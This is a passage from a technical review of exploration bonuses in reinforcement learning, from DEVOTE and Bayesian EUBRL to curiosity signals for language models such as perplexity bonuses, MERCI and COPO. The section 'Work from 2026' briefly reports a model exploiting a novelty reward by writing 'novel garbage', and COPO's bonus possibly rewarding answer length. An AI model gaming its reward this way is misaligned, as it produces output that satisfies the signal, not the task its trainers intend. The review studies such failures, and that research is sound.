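Diaz-Bone and colleagues combined their Fourier priors, separated loss, absolute remainders and partial resets in an agent called DEVOTE. They tested it in DeepSea, a spiral maze and a simulated cheetah environment with no task reward, so that only the exploration signal guided the agent. They measured coverage as the share of cells the agent reached, where each cell was a position in DeepSea and the maze, or a combination of two velocities for the cheetah.

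All the agents learned with soft actor-critic. The Thompson sampling agent had an ensemble of value functions with ordinary network priors. SOMBRL used the uncertainty of a learned model of the environment as its bonus. The table shows the results, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | DeepSea | Spiral maze | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| RND | Better than no bonus | Failed | Better than no bonus |
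| Thompson sampling | Little benefit | Good | Little benefit |
| SOMBRL | Better than no bonus | Better than no bonus | Better than no bonus |
| DEVOTE | Level with the best | Best | Best |

The team then removed DEVOTE's components one at a time. The next table shows each component's effect on coverage and on the uncertainty estimate.

| Component | Uncertainty estimate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
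| Fourier priors | Detect unfamiliar inputs better | Helped in the maze and more with the cheetah, but mattered less in DeepSea |
| Separated loss | Usually ranks states better | Helped in all three |
| Absolute remainders | Overstate long-run uncertainty when errors are independent | Helped in the maze and with the cheetah |
| Partial resets | Not designed to improve it | Helped most in the maze and less with the cheetah |

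Fourier priors and the separated loss each improved both the uncertainty estimate and coverage, which supports a link between calibration and exploration. The other two components complicate that link, because absolute remainders helped even though they make the signal less accurate, and resets helped even though they weren't meant to improve it. Resets keep the policy able to follow the signal, and without that ability even a perfectly calibrated signal would be of little use.

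Tests without a task reward are also a weak check on whether a bonus is the right size. Multiplying every bonus by ten does not change how policies rank by total bonus, although it does alter the balance with soft actor-critic's own reward for random behaviour. The size matters more when the agent also has a task. DEVOTE achieved the highest return in two such tests. In one, a four-legged robot earned rewards for moving towards a goal behind a wall. In the other, a robot arm earned rewards for lifting an object but received no information about where to put it. DEVOTE used a weight of 1 throughout, but it first rescaled its estimates of task value, so this result does not show that its uncertainty was right in units of reward.

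### Changing only the calibration

DEVOTE and RND differ in how they measure novelty, how they propagate it to earlier time steps and how they keep their networks adaptable. The Coin Flip Network and RND differ in the size, spread and decline of their bonuses, and in how they train on past data. If one agent explores better than another, the cause may be a more accurate bonus or any of these other differences.

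Researchers also usually tune λ separately for each method, which hides errors in a bonus's overall size. Comparisons between tuned agents therefore mostly test whether a bonus ranks states correctly and shrinks at a suitable rate.

A cleaner experiment would take one agent and distort its bonus in a known way. Squaring every bonus, for example, would change the sizes but keep the states in the same order. Shuffling the bonuses among states could then destroy that order while keeping the same set of values. Measuring exploration after each change would separate the effects of order and size. The learning-rate test by Schäfer and colleagues came close to this, but it varied only how fast the bonus declined and did not compare the bonus with the agent's actual uncertainty.

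### A Bayesian agent with a guarantee

In a small environment, an agent can compute its posterior exactly. Ma and Lee do this in EUBRL, the method that takes a weighted average of reward and bonus instead of adding them. The agent keeps beliefs about the next state and reward for every action, and repeats four steps:

1. It takes an action and updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule.
2. It computes the epistemic variance of the next state, E_T, and of the reward, E_R, and combines them as E = η(√E_T + √E_R), where η is a scale that the experimenter chooses.
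3. It replaces each estimated reward r̂ with (1 − P)r̂ + PE, where P is E divided by its largest possible value.
4. It finds the best policy for the average environment under its beliefs, using these new rewards.

The weighting limits the effect of early luck. If P = 0.7 and a lucky result raises r̂ by 1, the weighted average rises by only 0.3, whereas the sum of reward and bonus would rise by 1. But the average also equals r̂ + P(E − r̂), so uncertainty makes an action more attractive only while E is larger than r̂. The scale η must be large enough to keep E above r̂ when it matters. In the proof, η depends on the size of the environment and the accuracy required. Therefore, as with other provable bonuses, the version with the guarantee is not simply a posterior standard deviation.

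Ma and Lee first prove a guarantee for a version that uses visit counts, with uncertainty proportional to 1/√n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of optimal on all but about

SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) + S²A/(ε(1 − γ)²)

steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. S and A are again the numbers of states and actions. For 100 states, two actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this is 40 million steps, compared with 20 trillion from Strehl and Littman's formula. When ε is at most 1/(S(1 − γ)), the first term dominates, and no algorithm can improve on it by more than constants and logarithms. The guarantee is still far from practical. The constant in front of the first term is 1,780, which alone takes the example to more than 35 billion steps.

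For a Bayesian agent, the result depends on the prior. Uncertainty must fall as 1/√n, and the posterior averages must either stay close to the observed averages or differ from the true ones only by ordinary sampling error and a limited bias from the prior. Ma and Lee show that these conditions hold for a common pair of priors, a Dirichlet prior (a standard prior over probabilities) for the next state and a Gaussian prior for the average reward, when the amount of reward noise is known.

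An agent with a Normal-Gamma prior, which lets it learn how noisy the rewards are as well as their average, can become overconfident. In one of the settings from Ma and Lee's experiments, the agent's estimate of the average reward starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After ten rewards of zero, the standard deviation is only about 0.013, because the agent has seen no variation and concludes that there is almost no noise. If the action actually gives a reward of 1 on one try in ten and 0 otherwise, ten zeros in a row have a probability of 35%, and the true average of 0.1 is nearly eight posterior standard deviations from the agent's estimate. The agent applied Bayes' rule correctly, but it assumed that the rewards were Gaussian.

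Ma and Lee also construct a choice between two slot machines in which a confident but wrong prior misleads the agent even though its posterior is exact. With high probability, the agent keeps playing the worse machine indefinitely.

Ma and Lee nevertheless used the Normal-Gamma prior in their experiments, because it adapts to different amounts of noise, so the guarantee does not cover the agents they tested. In Chain, a five-state task where actions sometimes have the opposite effect, EUBRL's average return was 3,473, compared with 3,462 for Strehl and Littman's count-based agent and 3,078 for a Bayesian agent with no bonus. EUBRL's 11-point lead over the count-based agent is smaller than its standard error of 16. The agents differed more in a noisy version of DeepSea, where one variant of EUBRL solved the task without any failures.

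Another test changed only the measure of uncertainty. In LazyChain, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a reward at each end. Each step carries a penalty of 1, doing nothing carries no penalty, and the reward at the left end only offsets the penalties for getting there. Replacing the variance with mutual information made EUBRL slightly slower but gave it the highest overall success rate. Both measures come from the same kind of posterior, so this difference in exploration reflects which aspect of uncertainty the agent rewards, not how accurately it computes its beliefs.

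### The alarm that may never ring

Exact beliefs can also be wasted on the wrong bonus. Viteri and colleagues prove this in the alarm environment, where the agent's first action permanently selects inspection or play. The details are as follows:

- The alarm rings at tick 0, 1, 2 and so on, or never. The agent gives "never" a probability of 1/2, tick 0 a probability of 1/4, tick 1 a probability of 1/8, and so on.
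- Every observation is one of four labels, 0 to 3, and each label stands for a digit and a colour.
- If the agent inspects first, the digit shows whether the alarm will ever ring, and the colour is random. If it plays first, the whole label is random.
- After that, observations of the display and the alarm alternate. In inspection mode, the display always shows 0. In play mode, the agent's button sets the digit, and a coin flip sets the colour. The agent hears the alarm in either mode.

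Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by asking whether the record from one is enough to reconstruct what the other would have observed. An agent that inspected can reconstruct a playing agent's observations by flipping coins for the colours and copying the alarm signal. A playing agent can't reconstruct the inspection result, because silence so far is consistent with both a late alarm and no alarm. Any guess at the result will be wrong at least half the time in one of those two worlds. If the agent inspects with probability s, this minimum error is (1 − s)/2.

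Suppose the agent receives a count-based bonus of 1/√(N + 1) for each observation, where N is the exact number of times it has already seen that label. The bonuses for a label seen n times add up to roughly 2√n, so the total is larger when the agent spreads its observations over several labels. If the agent inspects, at most two of its observations differ from 0, and its total over H steps is at most 2√H + 2. If it plays and always presses the second button, it splits its observations between the alarm and the display, and its total is at least 2√(2H − 4) − 4. At H = 64, inspecting earns at most 18 and playing at least about 18.3. At H = 10,000, the bounds are 202 and about 279. Playing therefore earns the larger total from 64 steps on, and the switching point may be earlier.

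The result applies to counts of these four labels. An agent that counted something else, such as pairs of actions and observations, could behave differently.

A bonus for surprise fails for another reason. Here the agent makes the exact Bayesian forecast and receives −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gave to what it then observed. The expected surprise of the first observation is 2 bits whether the agent inspects or plays, because all four labels are equally likely either way, but only inspection gives it information about the alarm (1 bit). After that, each display observation adds 1 bit of surprise in play mode, because of the coin flip, and none in inspection mode. With γ = 0.99, playing earns about 50 bits more in total. Playing also earns more at every other discount below 1, so making the agent look further ahead does not help.

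The agent's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the bonus rewards total uncertainty, most of which is aleatoric here. Arguably, the playing agent loses little by its own estimate, because after ten silent alarm ticks its probability that the alarm will still ring has fallen to about 0.1%. The loss remains at 1/2 only because Viteri and colleagues judge a policy by the possible world in which it does worst, which for a playing agent is one where the alarm rings very late.

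### Four bits at once or three in turn

That objection does not apply to their next example, where an agent never learns a fact that had a prior probability of one half. There are 16 equally likely worlds, one for each string of four bits. One action, FULL, reveals all four bits at once. The other, PARTIAL, reveals the first three bits one at a time and never reveals the fourth.

The agent receives a reward each time its beliefs change. Besides information gain, Viteri and colleagues consider three ways to measure the change. The Brier reward sums the squared changes in each world's probability, the absolute reward sums the absolute changes, and the Hellinger reward sums the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities. The table gives the total reward without discounting.

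| Reward | FULL | PARTIAL |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.875 | 3 |

The absolute reward can be higher for an agent that learns less, if it learns in smaller steps. When the agent learns one bit, half of the remaining worlds double in probability and the other half drop to zero, so the absolute changes add up to 1. Learning three bits one at a time therefore gives a total reward of 3. When the agent learns all four bits at once, one world rises from 1/16 to 1 and the other 15 fall from 1/16 to 0, for a total of only 1.875. The Hellinger reward has the same fault, and both rewards favour PARTIAL for every discount factor from 0.9 upwards.

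Information gain and the Brier reward avoid this because their intermediate terms cancel on average, as the errors do in Curiosity-Critic. The expected total depends only on the agent's beliefs at the start and the end, so splitting the same evidence into more steps does not increase it. All four rewards favour inspection in the alarm environment at every discount below 1, so success there would not have revealed the problem.

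### When cumulative information gain works

Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain never prefers or ties with a strictly less informative policy under these conditions:

- There are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations.
- The prior gives every world a positive probability.
- The agent adds up information over its whole future without discounting.

One policy is strictly more informative than another if, given enough time, its record can be used to reproduce the other's observations as closely as desired, but not vice versa. The same result holds for the Brier reward. The agent doesn't need to be able to identify the true world.

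With finitely many worlds, a small average error means a small error in each one. If the average error is at most ε and the least likely world has probability a, the error in any world is at most ε/a. This argument fails in the alarm environment, which has infinitely many worlds and no smallest probability. An agent that plays forever eventually gains the same 2 bits, on average, as one that inspects, so their undiscounted totals are equal. Any discount factor below 1 favours inspection, because the inspecting agent learns sooner.

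The theorem also holds for some infinite sets of worlds if the prior has finite entropy and gives every world a positive probability, and if the set contains the limits of its own sequences of worlds. The alarm environment fails the last condition. As the alarm rings later and later, the worlds approach one in which inspection indicates that the alarm will ring but it never does, and the agent's set of possible worlds does not include that one.

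Discounting can create the opposite problem. Suppose one action reveals one bit immediately but prevents the agent from ever learning a second, while another action reveals both after 20 steps. With γ = 0.9, the two delayed bits are worth 2 × 0.9^20, or about 0.24, so the agent takes the single immediate bit. Discounted information gain is therefore a good guide only when the more complete answer comes soon enough.

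Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that is always higher for the strictly more informative policy, even with infinitely many worlds. The score drops for each experiment whose results cannot be reproduced from the policy's record. However, they prove that no algorithm can compute such a score for every policy. They tested a simplified version on 22 small sets of worlds. Its worst-case error was lower than the Brier reward's on 18, equal on two and higher on two. In an earlier test, it had not beaten the Brier reward at all.

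All these results are about policies that maximise a bonus exactly. An agent that learns by trial and error may inspect the machine many times before it settles on playing, and those early inspections can supply evidence that its final policy would never collect.

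## Do the same signals work for language models trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model generates text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers train the model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics. The text so far is the state, and the next token is the action.

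A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation, then makes answers with positive scores more likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right one scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

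Training can also narrow the range of answers a model produces. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that answers shift towards those that were already likely before training, and that performance gets worse on problems the model rarely solved.

Exact visit counts are as useless for language models as for video-game images. If the tokens of a 1,000-token answer have a typical probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 10^−97, so the model will almost certainly never write it again.

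### Perplexity and value heads

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried using a hash function to group similar answers and counting how often each group appeared. Most answers fell into the same few groups or neighbouring ones, so the counts were little help in identifying new reasoning. Their method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration, uses two other signals.

One comes from perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds its own answer. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, the bonus is

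B = −(1/T) Σ ln pₜ

which is the logarithm of the perplexity. The method adds ω min(|r|/3, B) to the reward r, where ω is a weight that declines during training. With rewards of 1 and −1, the cap is reached at a perplexity of about 1.4, and all answers above that get the same bonus.

The cap is meant to stop novelty from outweighing correctness, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel its effect. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, four with B = 0.1 and four with B = 0.3. With ω = 1, their rewards are −0.9 and −0.7, so their scores are −1 and +1. Training then makes the four less probable wrong answers more likely. Setting ω = 0.01 would give practically the same scores, so the size of the bonus hardly matters in such groups.

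The other signal needs a value network, which estimates the final reward from a partial answer. Dai and colleagues gave this network several output layers, or heads, and trained each on a random share ζ of the data. The bonus is the standard deviation of the heads' estimates. They prove that if values are linear in known features, this approaches

σ √((1 − ζ)/ζ) √(φᵀC⁻¹φ)

where σ is the noise in the returns and φᵀC⁻¹φ is the elliptical bonus. With ζ = 0.5, the factor containing ζ is 1, and the disagreement matches the posterior standard deviation of a linear model with a suitable prior. With ζ = 0.8 it is half as large, and with ζ = 1 it is zero, because every head fits the same data.

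Yet the experiments with two and four heads used ζ = 1. Four heads averaged 48.5% on four mathematics benchmarks with ζ = 1 and 48.4% with ζ = 0.5, so the property in the theorem probably did not cause the improvement. With ζ = 1, the heads can differ only through their starting weights and how training proceeds. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) found that random starting weights alone did not make a group of small language models differ enough.

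The table gives average accuracy on the same four benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion weights. PPO is an older training method that uses a value network.

| Training method | Bonus | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 48.2 |
| GRPO | Perplexity, constant weight | 48.2 |
| GRPO | Perplexity, weight declining linearly | 48.7 |
| GRPO | Perplexity, weight dropped abruptly | 50.6 |
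| PPO | None | 46.5 |
| PPO | Perplexity, weight dropped abruptly | 47.7 |
| PPO | Disagreement of 2 heads | 46.6 |
| PPO | Disagreement of 16 heads | 48.6 |

The perplexity bonus brought no average gain unless the experimenters reduced its weight on a schedule, whereas a measure of epistemic uncertainty should shrink by itself as the model learns. Disagreement among the heads did shrink without a schedule, and it was smaller on the training problems than on two sets of unfamiliar ones. This is some evidence that it tracks familiarity, although the sets may also differ in difficulty. The PPO gains are harder to attribute to the bonus, because the method also averages the heads to estimate values, and the comparison includes no agent that averages them without a bonus.

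### Calibration collapse

Dai and colleagues also tracked the perplexity of right and wrong answers during training. Early in ordinary GRPO training, right answers had lower perplexity than wrong ones, so the model was more confident when it was right. The gap shrank and eventually vanished, which Dai and colleagues call calibration collapse. With the perplexity bonus, the gap lasted throughout training.

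Despite its name, this finding concerns ranking, not whether the model's confidence is at the right level. It comes from one model and one training set.

Their explanation is that the bonus penalises confident mistakes. A wrong answer with B = 0.05 gets a reward of −0.95, while one with B = 0.3 gets −0.7. They prove that, among wrong answers, training reduces the probability of the confident ones most. But by the same theorem, training favours the less confident answers among the right ones. The bonus therefore tends to raise perplexity in both groups, and the theorem doesn't show that the gap between them will persist, which depends on how perplexity varies within each group.

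### A rare phrase for a known fact

Perplexity is a poor measure of ignorance, even in principle, because it also depends on wording. Suppose a model has computed that the answer is 56, and introduces it with "so the answer is" 90% of the time and "whence we obtain" 0.1% of the time. The common phrase adds 0.11 to the total surprise and the rare one adds 6.9, although the model's uncertainty about the answer is the same in both cases.

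The agent watching the alarm display earned bonuses from coin flips in its environment. With a perplexity bonus, the randomness comes from the model's own choices, so the bonus can be larger for an option the model has learned to avoid than for one it has never tried. For example, an agent in the maze might have opened a dead door 500 times and now choose it only 1% of the time. Its bonus for that door is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, compared with 0.69 for an untried door that it chooses half the time. The agent gets the larger bonus for the dead door because it has learned that the door is useless and now rarely chooses it.

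Unlike a visit count, which never falls, the probability of an old answer can fall during training. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* reports such a fall for the model's original solutions, right or wrong, so a perplexity bonus would increasingly reward the model for returning to them. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) rejects surprise as a measure of novelty for a similar reason. If an agent tries an approach, loses the record of it from its limited memory and tries it again, the approach will be surprising a second time.

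The empirical evidence points the same way. *SAGE* (2026) found that surprise responds mainly to rare wording and unusual numbers, and that entropy better marks the points where a solution could branch. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), a novelty score based on perplexity had little or no correlation with human judgments of an idea's novelty. A signal that tracked new ideas rather than new wording should have correlated more strongly, although these judgments don't measure what a model doesn't know.

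Computing surprise with a different model replaces one problem with another. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) rewards correct answers that have low probability under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. This keeps the target stable, but the reward measures distance from the original model. The frozen copy assigns a solution the same low probability even after the model in training has produced it a thousand times.

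*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that if a single trained model stands in for the whole posterior, there is no disagreement between possible models to measure. The epistemic term is then zero by definition, and missing knowledge counts as noise. The paper also cites experiments by Ahdritz and colleagues (2024) in which small networks reading a model's internal activations could separate unanswerable questions from those a larger model could answer. The activations therefore contain information about what the model doesn't know that the output probabilities don't show.

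### Pseudo-counts over reasoning

*Count Counts* introduces MERCI, which applies coin-flip counting to such activations. A separate copy of the language model processes each answer, and a small network estimates an inverse count, 1/N, from the activations at each token.

Adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text, so the model has nothing to learn about transitions. MERCI therefore treats the agent's uncertainty as uncertainty about reward and, following the uncertainty Bellman equation, sums the variances over tokens before taking the square root. This fits the mathematics tasks poorly because the checker rewards only the finished answer. The reward for every earlier token is known to be zero, so the only uncertainty is whether the finished answer will be right, and the sum counts that uncertainty many times.

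The practical formula also departs from the theory by dividing the sum by the length of the answer. If every token has an inverse count of 0.01 and none is left out, the bonus is 0.1 whether the answer has 100 tokens or 1,000. Without the division, it would be 1 for the shorter answer and about 3.2 for the longer one. Dividing by length removes an incentive to write long answers, but the bonus is no longer the standard deviation of the total reward.

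MERCI then standardises the bonuses within each group of answers to the same problem and sets negative values to zero. Standardising discards the bonuses' absolute size, so two answers with raw bonuses of 1 and 0.5 get the same values as two with 0.01 and 0.005. The standardised bonus therefore cannot fade as the model gains experience. MERCI instead reduces the bonus's weight on a schedule.

Finally, MERCI caps the bonus at half the size of the answer's ordinary score. If all the answers are wrong, that score is zero, and so is the bonus. The bonus can therefore change how much the model learns from a problem it sometimes solves, but it gives no guidance on a problem the model has never solved, which is the situation where the agent in the maze most needed a bonus.

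The table shows results on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with GRPO. The last column is the share of problems solved at least once in 8 to 256 attempts, depending on the benchmark.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 40.5 | 65.8 |
| MERCI | 42.2 | 67.4 |
| Standard deviations summed instead of variances | 41.9 | 66.2 |
| No selection of strong, adjacent signals | 41.2 | 65.6 |
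| No removal of irrelevant text | 38.9 | 63.8 |

MERCI also helped when added to DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, raising average accuracy from 42.2% to 44.9%. On a database query-writing task, adding it to GRPO raised accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset from 74.7% to 78.0%. Some of the larger gains come from only a few problems. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a competition with 30 problems in the test set, the share solved at least once rose from 50% to 60% when MERCI was added to GRPO, or three more problems.

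Removing irrelevant text determined whether the bonus helped or harmed, while the way variances are added made little difference. The network gave high values to new lines of reasoning, but also to Python code that the model wrote but could not run. The experimenters used rules to exclude such code, along with repetition and rare characters. The code may well have been unfamiliar, but learning more about it would not have helped to solve the problems. The experimenters checked the counts only by looking at which tokens scored highly, so the accuracy of the counts on text remains unknown.

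### Counting answers to open-ended prompts

Many prompts have no answer that a program can check. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, use pseudo-counts when a model learns from preferences between answers. Their method, COPO, repeats a cycle:

1. The language model writes a new answer to each prompt.
2. A smaller model ranks it against two existing answers, and the method keeps the best and the worst.
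3. A coin-flip network learns pseudo-counts for pairs of prompt and answer, using the activations of a fixed language model.
4. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and adds a bonus of 1/√(N + λ) for answers with low pseudo-counts N, where λ is a small constant.

The bonus comes from a regret bound for linear rewards, in which uncertainty has the elliptical form. Bai and colleagues state that this becomes the average count-based bonus when every prompt-answer pair has its own feature, but the two are not equal in general. If a model chooses equally between two answers to one prompt, each with N + λ = 1, the elliptical term is √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 0.71, while the average bonus is 1. The count version is never smaller, but it does not account for how preferences are learned. A comparison shows only which answer is better, so what the model learns from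 an answer depends on what the answer is compared with.

The team measured how often a judge preferred each model's answers to reference answers, with a correction for length. After three cycles, COPO scored 26.9% with the Zephyr-7B model, against 22.2% for the same kind of training without a bonus. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, COPO scored 35.5%, against 33.2% without a bonus.

The bonus may also have rewarded length. In Zephyr's last cycle, the average answer grew from 1,655 to 1,739 characters. The raw win rate rose by a point, but the win rate corrected for length fell slightly from its peak of 27.2%. Bai and colleagues suggest that longer answers can count as novel simply because earlier ones were shorter.

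### Work from 2026

RND has the same difficulty with new wording. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) computed RND's error on a model's activations and averaged it over each answer. When they rewarded novelty in wrong answers too, the model could get more reward by writing what they call "novel garbage", so they gave the bonus only to correct answers.

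Even then, adding the bonus to DAPO made answers more varied in wording but slightly less accurate. On five mathematics benchmarks, the average for Qwen3-1.7B fell from 45.6% to 45.1%. Scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions fell below those of the model before training. The bonus used activations from the model being trained, so a text's error could change simply because the model's weights had changed.

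The same signal helped when a separate model received it. Punjwani and Goldblum trained one copy of the model with the bonus, then used its shortest correct answers to train a second copy that never received a novelty reward. With the same number of reinforcement learning updates, the second copy scored 48.9%. Learning from short, correct answers may explain part of that gain. Replacing RND with an elliptical bonus or one based on distance to earlier answers lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points, so these scores are weak evidence of which signal measures ignorance best.

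Disagreement between language models is hard to maintain. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) attached five small sets of trainable weights, called adapters, to one frozen language model. The bonus measured the adapters' disagreement as the mutual information between the next token and the choice of adapter. All five adapters trained on the same answers, and their disagreement almost vanished within two epochs.

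The team then added a term to the loss that pushes the adapters apart. This raised the average mutual information in the last epoch from 0.0000066 to 0.022, more than 3,000 times as much, on a problem about packing circles into a square. The best solution improved slightly, from 2.6302 to 2.6359. Across four mathematical problems, the full method found better solutions than a single adapter on three, in one run each. However, the size of the mutual information doesn't measure how much the model has yet to learn, since a term in the loss can change it so much.

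Another way to avoid rewarding rare wording is to count something other than words. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave a search agent a bonus for retrieving a set of pages that no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved. The bonus brought no visible benefit, though a hardware conflict stopped the run after 700 of its 1,000 steps. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists a method by Song and colleagues that gives count-style bonuses to outcomes, such as final answers, which repeat even though the reasoning that leads to them does not.

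A limited search of the 2026 literature found no study that compares an exploration bonus for language models with an independent measure of the model's epistemic uncertainty. The studies above evaluate their bonuses mainly by accuracy, variety or the best solution found. A direct test looks feasible, at least for value heads. A language model can resume from any partial answer, so an experimenter could check the heads against Monte Carlo returns, as Diaz-Bone and colleagues did for the cart and pole.
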